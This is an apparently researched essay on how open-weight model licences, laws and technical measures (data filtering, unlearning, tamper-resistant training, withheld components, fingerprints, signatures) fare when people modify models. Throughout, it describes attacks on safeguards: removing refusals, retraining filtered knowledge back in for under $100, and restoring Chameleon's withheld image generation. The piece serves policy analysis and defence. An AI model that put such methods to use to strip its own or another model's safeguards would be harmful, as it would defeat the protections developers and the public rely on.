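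Meta could have required people to accept the policy before downloading, as it did with earlier models, and that might have created a contract with them. But any of them could have passed the files on under Apache 2.0, and the next person would have received Meta's permission without seeing the policy.

A company that hosts Glimmer for customers can still enforce rules of its own, whatever licence Meta chose.

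### Licences that pass restrictions on

The licence for Meta's earlier models included an acceptable use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the harms Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid correspond to the uses the policy prohibited. Someone who trained away the model's refusals could get harmful answers from it, but the licence still prohibited those uses.

Responsible AI licences, or RAIL, apply a similar idea to whole chains of derivatives. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, includes one adapted from the licence for BLOOM, an early open language model. People who make a derivative can release it under different terms, but those terms must include at least the same restrictions on use. If one person fine-tunes the model and another merges the result with a second model, the original restrictions still apply to the merged model, along with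 any that came with the second model.

Stable Diffusion used a licence from this family. It banned uses such as harassment but didn't require anyone to keep the safety checker. Removing the checker therefore didn't breach the licence, but using the generator to harass someone did, even with the checker in place. This is a sensible approach because the checker also blocked harmless pictures, but it let people publish versions without the checker for anyone to use.

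Later licences dealt with safeguards directly. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* required users to follow an acceptable use policy, which banned deliberately removing safety measures or enabling functions that Meta had disabled. People who distributed copies had to include a notice, and anyone who released a model they had built using Llama had to begin its name with "Llama". If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the licence and require them to delete the model.

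NVIDIA's Open Model License covers derivatives as well as the original model. A 2025 version automatically ended the rights of anyone who disabled a guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. That wording suits models with separable parts, because a hospital can replace a general filter with a medical one but can't run the model without a filter. Black Forest Labs, a German company, went further in 2025 with its image editor FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], whose terms required users to run a content filter or have a person review the pictures.

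### Llama's ban on multimodal use in the EU

One of Meta's licence restrictions depended on whether a model could process images. According to IntuitionLabs' *open weight ai model licenses*, Meta withheld the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU, although people there could still use products containing them. Every Llama 4 model that Meta released could process images, so the restriction applied to all of them.

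Llama 3.2 shows more clearly how such a rule treats separate parts. EU developers could use its smaller, text-only models. Meta built the larger ones by adding vision to Llama 3.1 text models without changing their weights. An EU company could therefore use the Llama 3.1 language model by itself but had no licence for the version with vision attached.

An EU company couldn't have avoided Llama 4's licence exclusion by removing the model's vision encoder, because it had no permission to copy or modify the model. If an American company had published a text-only derivative, the derivative's status in the EU would have been less clear. The exclusion applied to "multimodal models", and the derivative would no longer have been one, but it would still have contained weights from a model that Meta had withheld from the EU.

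Meta said in 2024 that it was holding back multimodal models because European regulation was unpredictable, so this restriction wasn't aimed at misuse. Glimmer also has vision, but its licence has no such exclusion.

### Amazon's ban on bypassing safeguards

Amazon released Ergo, a text-only model for programming and agents, on 1 December 2026. The company promoted the open weights as a way for customers to control the model and customise it with their own data (Amazon, 2026). *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the licence limits this control. People may fine-tune, change, share and sell the model if they include the licence with every copy. They must always follow the acceptable use policy, which bans fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards.

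According to Cornelißen, versions with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face by the day after the release. Cornelißen concludes that anyone who uses one violates the licence, even if someone else did the editing. The restriction would then cover most people who want such a model, since they download it ready-made.

A ban on "deliberately" removing safeguards does not cover many of the people who weaken them. Someone who adds vision to Ergo, or fine-tunes it on harmless company documents, may lower its refusal rate without meaning to. The ban can also apply to safety researchers. OpenAI had to remove gpt-oss's refusals to find out what an attacker could do with it, and an outside researcher would need an exception or Amazon's permission to run the same test on Ergo.

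Ergo's size limits who can break these rules at home. The smallest official version is 626 GB and needs at least four of Nvidia's largest data-centre graphics cards. Most users will therefore rent access from a host, and Amazon can identify a host much more easily than a person running a model on a laptop. Amazon will also have a direct agreement with many of the larger hosts, because a company that hosts Ergo for others needs a separate contract if its total revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $20 million over twelve months.

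The table compares these licences.

| Licence | Example | Limits on purpose | Conditions for sharing a modified copy | Ban on removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Muse Glimmer | None | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | No |
| MIT | DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | None | Keep the copyright and permission notice | No |
| RAIL | Stable Diffusion | List of banned uses | Pass on at least the same restrictions | No |
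| Llama 3.2 Community License | Llama 3.2 | Acceptable use policy | Include the licence and a notice; begin a new model's name with "Llama" | Yes |
| Amazon's Ergo licence | Ergo | Acceptable use policy | Include the licence | Yes |

Meta also went back to a licence of its own for its larger model, Muse Spark Open. The Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a compressed derivative, has the same licence label. The two Muse models therefore have different permissions, and a developer who combines parts of both has to follow the terms of each.

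### Can developers enforce these terms?

A developer's legal position depends partly on whether copyright protects model weights. US copyright law protects original expression by a human author, and an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine can't be the author. Training software calculates a model's weights and nobody chooses any particular one, which is a strong argument against protection. But people select the data, design the network and decide how to train it, so the weights arguably reflect their creative choices. No court seems to have settled the question.

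Whether copyright protects a model's weights affects whom its developer can sue. Suppose Ana accepts Amazon's terms, removes Ergo's refusals and gives the modified weights to Ben, who hasn't accepted the terms. If copyright protects the weights, Ben needs a licence to copy them, and Amazon could sue both. If it doesn't, Amazon would have to rely mainly on contract law, which would let it sue Ana but probably not Ben. In the EU, developers might also try to use the right that protects investment in databases, but it is doubtful whether weights count as a database.

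Some licences are written to bind people like Ben anyway. Under the *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, anyone who downloads or uses the image generator, or makes a derivative of it, agrees to the terms. A court might accept this for a company that had clearly read the terms, but the argument would be harder to make against someone who found a renamed copy with no licence attached.

The developer also has to find the person, who may have used a pseudonym. Microsoft had an easier task when a group used stolen login credentials to bypass the safeguards of its hosted AI service, because it could start from the service's own records. It sued in late 2024, and by February 2025 it had identified four of the group's developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft wouldn't have had those records if the group had used a downloaded model.

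In the known cases where developers acted against copies of their weights, the weights had been leaked. After someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, which removed a program for downloading it. Websites usually comply with such notices without a court ruling, so the removal doesn't show that Meta owned a copyright. The leaked weights continued to circulate. When someone leaked a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, its chief executive suggested on the download page that the uploader credit Mistral.

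No court seems to have published a judgment against anyone for removing an open model's refusals. Developers have little reason to sue. A lawsuit would cost money and could end with a ruling that copyright doesn't protect their weights, while the modified files would stay available elsewhere.

### What hosting sites remove

Websites that host models can act faster than courts and don't have to prove a breach of licence. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan because of the harm it might cause. A YouTuber had made the model by training an open model on posts from an extremist forum. The site's rules prohibit certain content, such as sexual material involving children, but it still hosts thousands of models modified to remove their refusals, so that modification alone is evidently not enough to get a model taken down.

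Payment companies can influence these decisions too. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content has to act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. This rule helps when a model's purpose is clearly criminal, but it is less useful against a general model that refuses fewer requests, because publishing such a model is not in itself illegal in most places. Amazon could still report the modified copies of Ergo to Hugging Face for breach of licence, and the site could remove them without deciding whether they are dangerous.

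### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

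Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

A common estimate of training compute is

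operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate the weight changes. Without its vision encoder, Glimmer has 27.8 billion parameters, so each training token takes about 1.67 × 10¹¹ operations. The table compares the computation needed for several changes with the substitute threshold, using illustrative amounts of training data.

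| Change to Glimmer | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the vision encoder or drafter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove refusals with 100 examples of 1,000 tokens, used three times | 300,000 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1/670,000 |
| Fine-tune for a new purpose | 100 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1/2,000 |
| Retrain the language model to use a new vision encoder | 1 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1/200 |
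| Reach the threshold | 200 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 1 |

Editing the weights directly takes even less computing than fine-tuning, because the software only has to run the model on some prompts and then adjust the weights once. The real threshold for Glimmer is probably higher than the substitute figure. If Meta trained it on 10 trillion tokens, for example, the threshold would be a third of the training computation, or about 5.6 × 10²³ operations, and removing the refusals would use about one part in 11 million of that.

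The threshold is higher still for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the substitute threshold for modifying such a model is a third of that figure. People can therefore use 100 times as much computing to modify these potentially more dangerous models as they can for other models before they count as providers.

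Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because removing safeguards takes so little computing. The criticism is fair about misuse, but the test has a reasonable purpose. Heavy retraining is more likely to give a model new abilities, and compute is fairly easy to estimate. A test based on refusals would measure the risk of misuse more directly, but it would require every modifier to run safety evaluations. It could also turn a small business into a regulated provider because harmless fine-tuning had weakened its model's refusals. A rule that covered only deliberate removal of safeguards would avoid this, but the authorities would still have to find the person responsible.

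If a modifier became a provider, the guidelines would limit their duties to the modification. For an ordinary model, they would mainly have to document the change and the data used for it. These duties don't require the modifier to restore the model's refusals.

A company can also count as a model's provider, regardless of compute, if it builds the model into a product for the EU market even though the developer has clearly excluded the EU. An exclusion like Llama 4's could therefore leave a European company with the developer's duties and no licence.

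The Act treats finished systems separately from models. Under Article 25, someone can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a system's purpose. A school that used a general chatbot to grade exams could become a provider this way without altering the model's weights, while a person who removed the chatbot's refusals and kept using it to write stories would not. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying much of the high-risk regime, so the timing of these duties has been less certain than that of the duties for models.

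### Who pays if a modified model causes harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has no compute threshold. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. A change can be substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen. Removing a model's refusals could therefore be a substantial change, even though it takes almost no computing.

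Gomes therefore lists product liability among the tools for dealing with modified models. It applies mainly to businesses, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a version of Glimmer with its refusals removed would probably be exempt, but a company that charged for access to the same model would not. The company would also not be excused if the defect in its product came from a free component.

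Victims would still have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury. If a paid chatbot without refusals gave a teenager dangerous medical advice, a court could plausibly find that the public was entitled to expect more safety. If a criminal used the same chatbot to write fraudulent e-mails, the directive probably wouldn't help the victims, since it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses.

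### US and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a "frontier" model. It also requires frontier developers to publish safety information before they release a substantially modified version of such a model. But a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or planning to use, that much computing themselves, so the law applies to a large company that retrains its own model but not to an outsider who downloads the model and removes its refusals. Glimmer is far below the threshold, which a model of its size would reach only after training on about 600 trillion tokens.

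The British government has targeted one kind of derivative more directly. A bill it introduced in 2025 made it a crime to possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. Such a rule applies regardless of the amount of computing used or the terms of the licence.

China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, cover services offered to the public. A company that provides a modified model to users in mainland China is responsible for what the model generates, even if another company trained the original, and may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a business that modifies Glimmer only for internal use does not have to register under them.

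## Which technical measures survive modification?

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data survives modification better than any other safeguard researchers have tested on open models. Someone who has the missing material can still teach it to the model, in some cases for less than $100. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training usually fail sooner. Fingerprints can survive many changes, but they only help people trace a model's origin.

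### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data aims to keep a model from learning dangerous information, whereas refusal training teaches it not to reveal that information. The developer searches the training text for documents on, say, making viruses more infectious, and removes them before training starts. An attacker who later strips out the model's refusals gets a model that answers dangerous requests but lacks the filtered information.

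O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks.
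2. A small classifier scored each document that contained two or more of the terms, and the program removed those that scored too high.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. For the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught. These made up 8.4% of the main training documents and included many harmless ones.

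O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology that Meta also used on Glimmer. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no clear decline.

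To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so a company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

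### Supplying the knowledge again

A user can get around the filter by putting the missing information in the prompt, without changing any weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A scaffold with a search tool could supply such text automatically, so adding a part can restore access to the information that filtering removed.

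O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the papers themselves, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so for an agent that could combine hundreds of papers and then help plan the work.

They also tried circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes text on a chosen subject. This stopped filtered models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

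Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It works less well for general tendencies, such as using offensive language or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. They leave open whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer networks. They also note that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, so the results depend on how the filtering is done.

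Glimmer scored 86.5% on the hazardous biology test, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%. A filter for a model like Glimmer would therefore have to keep out much more knowledge than theirs did. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large and capable as Glimmer.

### What it costs to undo a filter

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about ten hours on a single high-end graphics card, at a rental cost of about $50. It estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to use it.

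The data may be the harder part to get. O'Brien and colleagues report that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. But an attacker would need only the training documents, not the tests.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data is freely available. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, and scientists use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. Because such models might help someone design a dangerous virus, the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

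Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing viral sequences, most of which are in public databases. Performance on viral sequences returned to the level of an unfiltered model at every size. The cost rose with model size, reaching $47 to $79 for the largest model, so much larger models might be considerably more expensive to restore. For now, they recommend controlling access to the models or the data as well.

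### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In their most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict the marker.

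Token filtering left the largest model so weak on medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams, while its scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology.

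Rathi and Radford found that filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, contrary to the objection that a model might need to understand a subject in order to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suspect that the model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

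Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and trained the model against the unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that their filter had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. These are the results for a model with about 1 billion parameters:

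| Method | Fine-tuning needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 × |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 × |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 × |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 × |

Suppression barely affected the model's general performance, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology. The advantage of suppression also grew with model size, from about 3 times the fine-tuning at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. Glimmer is almost 30 times larger still, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that size.

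Even the best result is small in absolute terms. At O'Brien and colleagues' batch size, an attacker would train on 2.09 million tokens in about 64 steps.

Document filtering withstood 305 million tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' study but only 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. The studies used different models, subjects and tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of medical writing long before it learns many facts. The multiples in the table are therefore more informative than the token counts.

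### Unlearning and training for tamper resistance

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal vectors for the unwanted subject towards a random vector and keeps those for other subjects roughly where they were. This takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered text.

Fine-tuning usually restores unlearned knowledge quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that recent studies reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the unlearning method RMU took one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning as undoing their best token filter. RMU initially made the model worse at medicine, but its performance recovered almost as soon as fine-tuning started. This suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the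 weights.

Training for tamper resistance tries to prepare for the attack. If w stands for the model's weights and A(w) for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for weights that minimise

loss of usefulness(w) + λ × harm(A(w)),

where λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. Ordinary safety training considers only the harm done by w itself. The weakness is that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

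Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack them, the best withstand only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *TamperBench* also tested 21 open models against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each attack. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test.

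At least one attack pushed every one of the 21 models above a harmfulness score of 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. The most successful defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Two other defences reduced Llama models to 7–9% on the general knowledge test, which is no better than guessing, and attackers could still make those models produce harmful answers.

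Larger models were no safer. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

These defences may be more useful against accidents. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. They had tuned Booster against that weak attack, and it failed against a full-strength one. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages might unknowingly include a few harmful examples, and a defence like this could keep them from weakening the model's refusals.

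Developers can also combine unlearning with distillation. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn a subject, then trained a new model from scratch to imitate that model. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one that learned only from harmless data. The method would suit Glimmer, because Meta trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark and could first have made a copy of Muse Spark unlearn dangerous biology. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee's team tested the method only on models with up to 500 million parameters and against attacks of up to 500 steps.

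### Withholding a part

A developer can also withhold an ability it considers risky. Meta tried this in June 2024 with Chameleon, a model that handles pictures and text in the same way. Chameleon turns a picture into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a set of 8,192, so it can generate pictures one token at a time, as it does text. Meta published research versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters that accepted pictures but produced only text, and said it was not releasing the image generation model at that time.

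A few weeks later, researchers released Anole, a version of the smaller model that could generate pictures again. They had fine-tuned it on 5,859 images, or about 6 million image tokens, for roughly 30 minutes on eight graphics cards. If each card rents for $2 an hour, that would cost $8.

The researchers froze almost the whole model and trained fewer than 40 million parameters, less than 0.6% of the total. These were the weights in the last layer that score each image token. The model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so scoring 8,192 image tokens takes about 34 million weights. The other layers had already learned how pictures are put together, so they had to repair only the final step.

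A model that never learned an ability is harder to change in this way. Amazon's text-only Ergo, for example, has no hidden vision to restore, so an outsider would have to attach a vision encoder and train the system on pictures. As a thorough example of this process, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, added vision to a text model they had trained on 1 trillion tokens. The additional training was equivalent to 330 billion tokens, about 55,000 times as many as Anole needed.

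The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because Brown and colleagues compared designs and didn't look for the cheapest way to add vision. An outsider could start with a ready-made encoder and public data, as others did with Llama 2, and get a less capable result at much lower cost. Ergo's size would probably be the bigger obstacle. Brown and colleagues also found that models were worse at interpreting pictures if these were introduced only late in training, so a text-only release may limit how well added vision works.

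Chameleon's image generation was hard to withhold because most of it was in layers also used for text. A developer could instead plan for removal from the start. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, for example by letting documents on that subject change only those weights. The developer deletes those weights before release and can keep a complete version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

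Separability helps safety here because the public never receives the dangerous part. The measure still fails if a small amount of fine-tuning can rebuild the missing part from what is left, as happened with Chameleon. The complete version would also need good security, because a leak would undo the measure for everyone.

### Making parts inseparable

If users can delete a safeguard, a developer could try to make the model useless without it, but users could bypass the simplest version of this. In that version, the developer trains a language model to produce nonsense unless a filter first approves the request and passes on a secret code. The filter would run on the user's own computer, so the user could record the code from a harmless request and send it with every harmful one. Using a different code for each request wouldn't help much, because the user has the program that generates or checks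 the codes.

A second approach is to train the language model itself to do the filtering. There would then be no separate filter file to delete, but this would be a form of refusal training, which people can remove by editing the weights.

Other researchers have tried to make a model break when someone tampers with it. In a defence called SDD, the developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who trains this habit away should also damage the model's general ability. SDD did not work as intended on the two models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Across malicious attacks that left the models' abilities largely intact, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the figure without the defence.

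A developer could also make vision inseparable by having no separate vision encoder. Brown and colleagues measured what this would cost in performance. They trained models of several designs from scratch with the same data and total computing power, and compared their scores on questions about pictures. These are the results for models with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model:

| Design | All picture questions | Text and charts in pictures | Text-only tests |
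|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vision encoder | 44.4% | 38.2% | 49.7% |
| No vision-only weights | 39.0% | 25.2% | 50.7% |
| No vision-only weights, larger language model | 38.6–38.8% | 25.1–29.3% | 51.2–51.4% |
| Vision-only weights in the language model's first eight layers | 45.0% | 36.0% | 50.4% |

The model did worse without vision-only weights, especially at reading text and charts. Enlarging the language model by the size of the missing vision encoder didn't help. Across models with 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, the design without vision-only weights needed about three times as much computing power to match the design that had them.

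Placing the vision-only weights inside the language model avoided this loss and made the model quicker to start answering. Users could still remove those weights, because the software skips them when it processes text, and the remaining text model would work exactly as before. A developer who wanted to prevent this would have to accept the less efficient design. In Glimmer's case, that would only stop people from removing a part that contains none of its known safeguards.

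The market doesn't seem to be moving firmly toward models without encoders either. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released its model Inkling without an encoder, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and signatures

Other measures help people trace a model without changing its abilities. They could supply some of the information lost when people rename, merge or compress models without recording where they came from.

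A **fingerprint** identifies a model. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues trained models to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. The developer can later check whether a suspicious model gives that answer to the phrase. In their tests, the fingerprints survived light forms of fine-tuning and didn't affect normal use.

A fingerprint can identify a model even if modification erases part of it. Suppose a developer plants 20 secret phrases, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer to each. If fine-tuning erases half of them, the other ten still match. If the answers are independent, the chance that an unrelated model would match exactly ten is about one in 600 trillion.

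Researchers can also compare two models without planting anything in them. In *REEF* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave both models the same text and measured how similar their internal vectors were. The method recognised derivatives after repeated fine-tuning, merging and the removal of some weights. It should also work after 4-bit compression, which changes a model's behaviour only slightly. However, it requires the suspect model's weights, so it can't identify a model behind a website that shows only its answers.

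A **watermark** marks a model's output, for example by making the model choose certain words slightly more often. The software that picks the tokens often adds the watermark, so a user who runs the model themselves can switch the watermark off. Developers have therefore tried to train watermarks into the weights. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested existing methods against fine-tuning, merging and compression, and concluded that they were not durable. Bengio and colleagues write that simple changes to the content can also remove or forge many marks.

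In *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024), Cong, Ran and colleagues found that a fingerprint could survive when someone merged the model with another, but a watermark in the weights could not.

A **signature** shows who published a file and whether it has changed since. The developer's software calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool that does this for AI models.

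A signature check is designed to fail if even a single weight changes. To keep a record of modifications, each person who changes the model has to sign the new version and name each version it came from. If someone compressed Glimmer and another person then merged the compressed copy with a second model, a complete chain would lead back to Meta and to the second model's developer. A hospital could use this record to avoid models with gaps in their history, or to find out whether a flaw in the original affects its copy.

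People who remove a model's refusals can leave the record out, so a missing signature is weak evidence of what they did. Fingerprints are more useful here because they work without the modifier's cooperation. Amazon could use one to recognise renamed copies of Ergo on a public website, but not copies that people run on their own machines.
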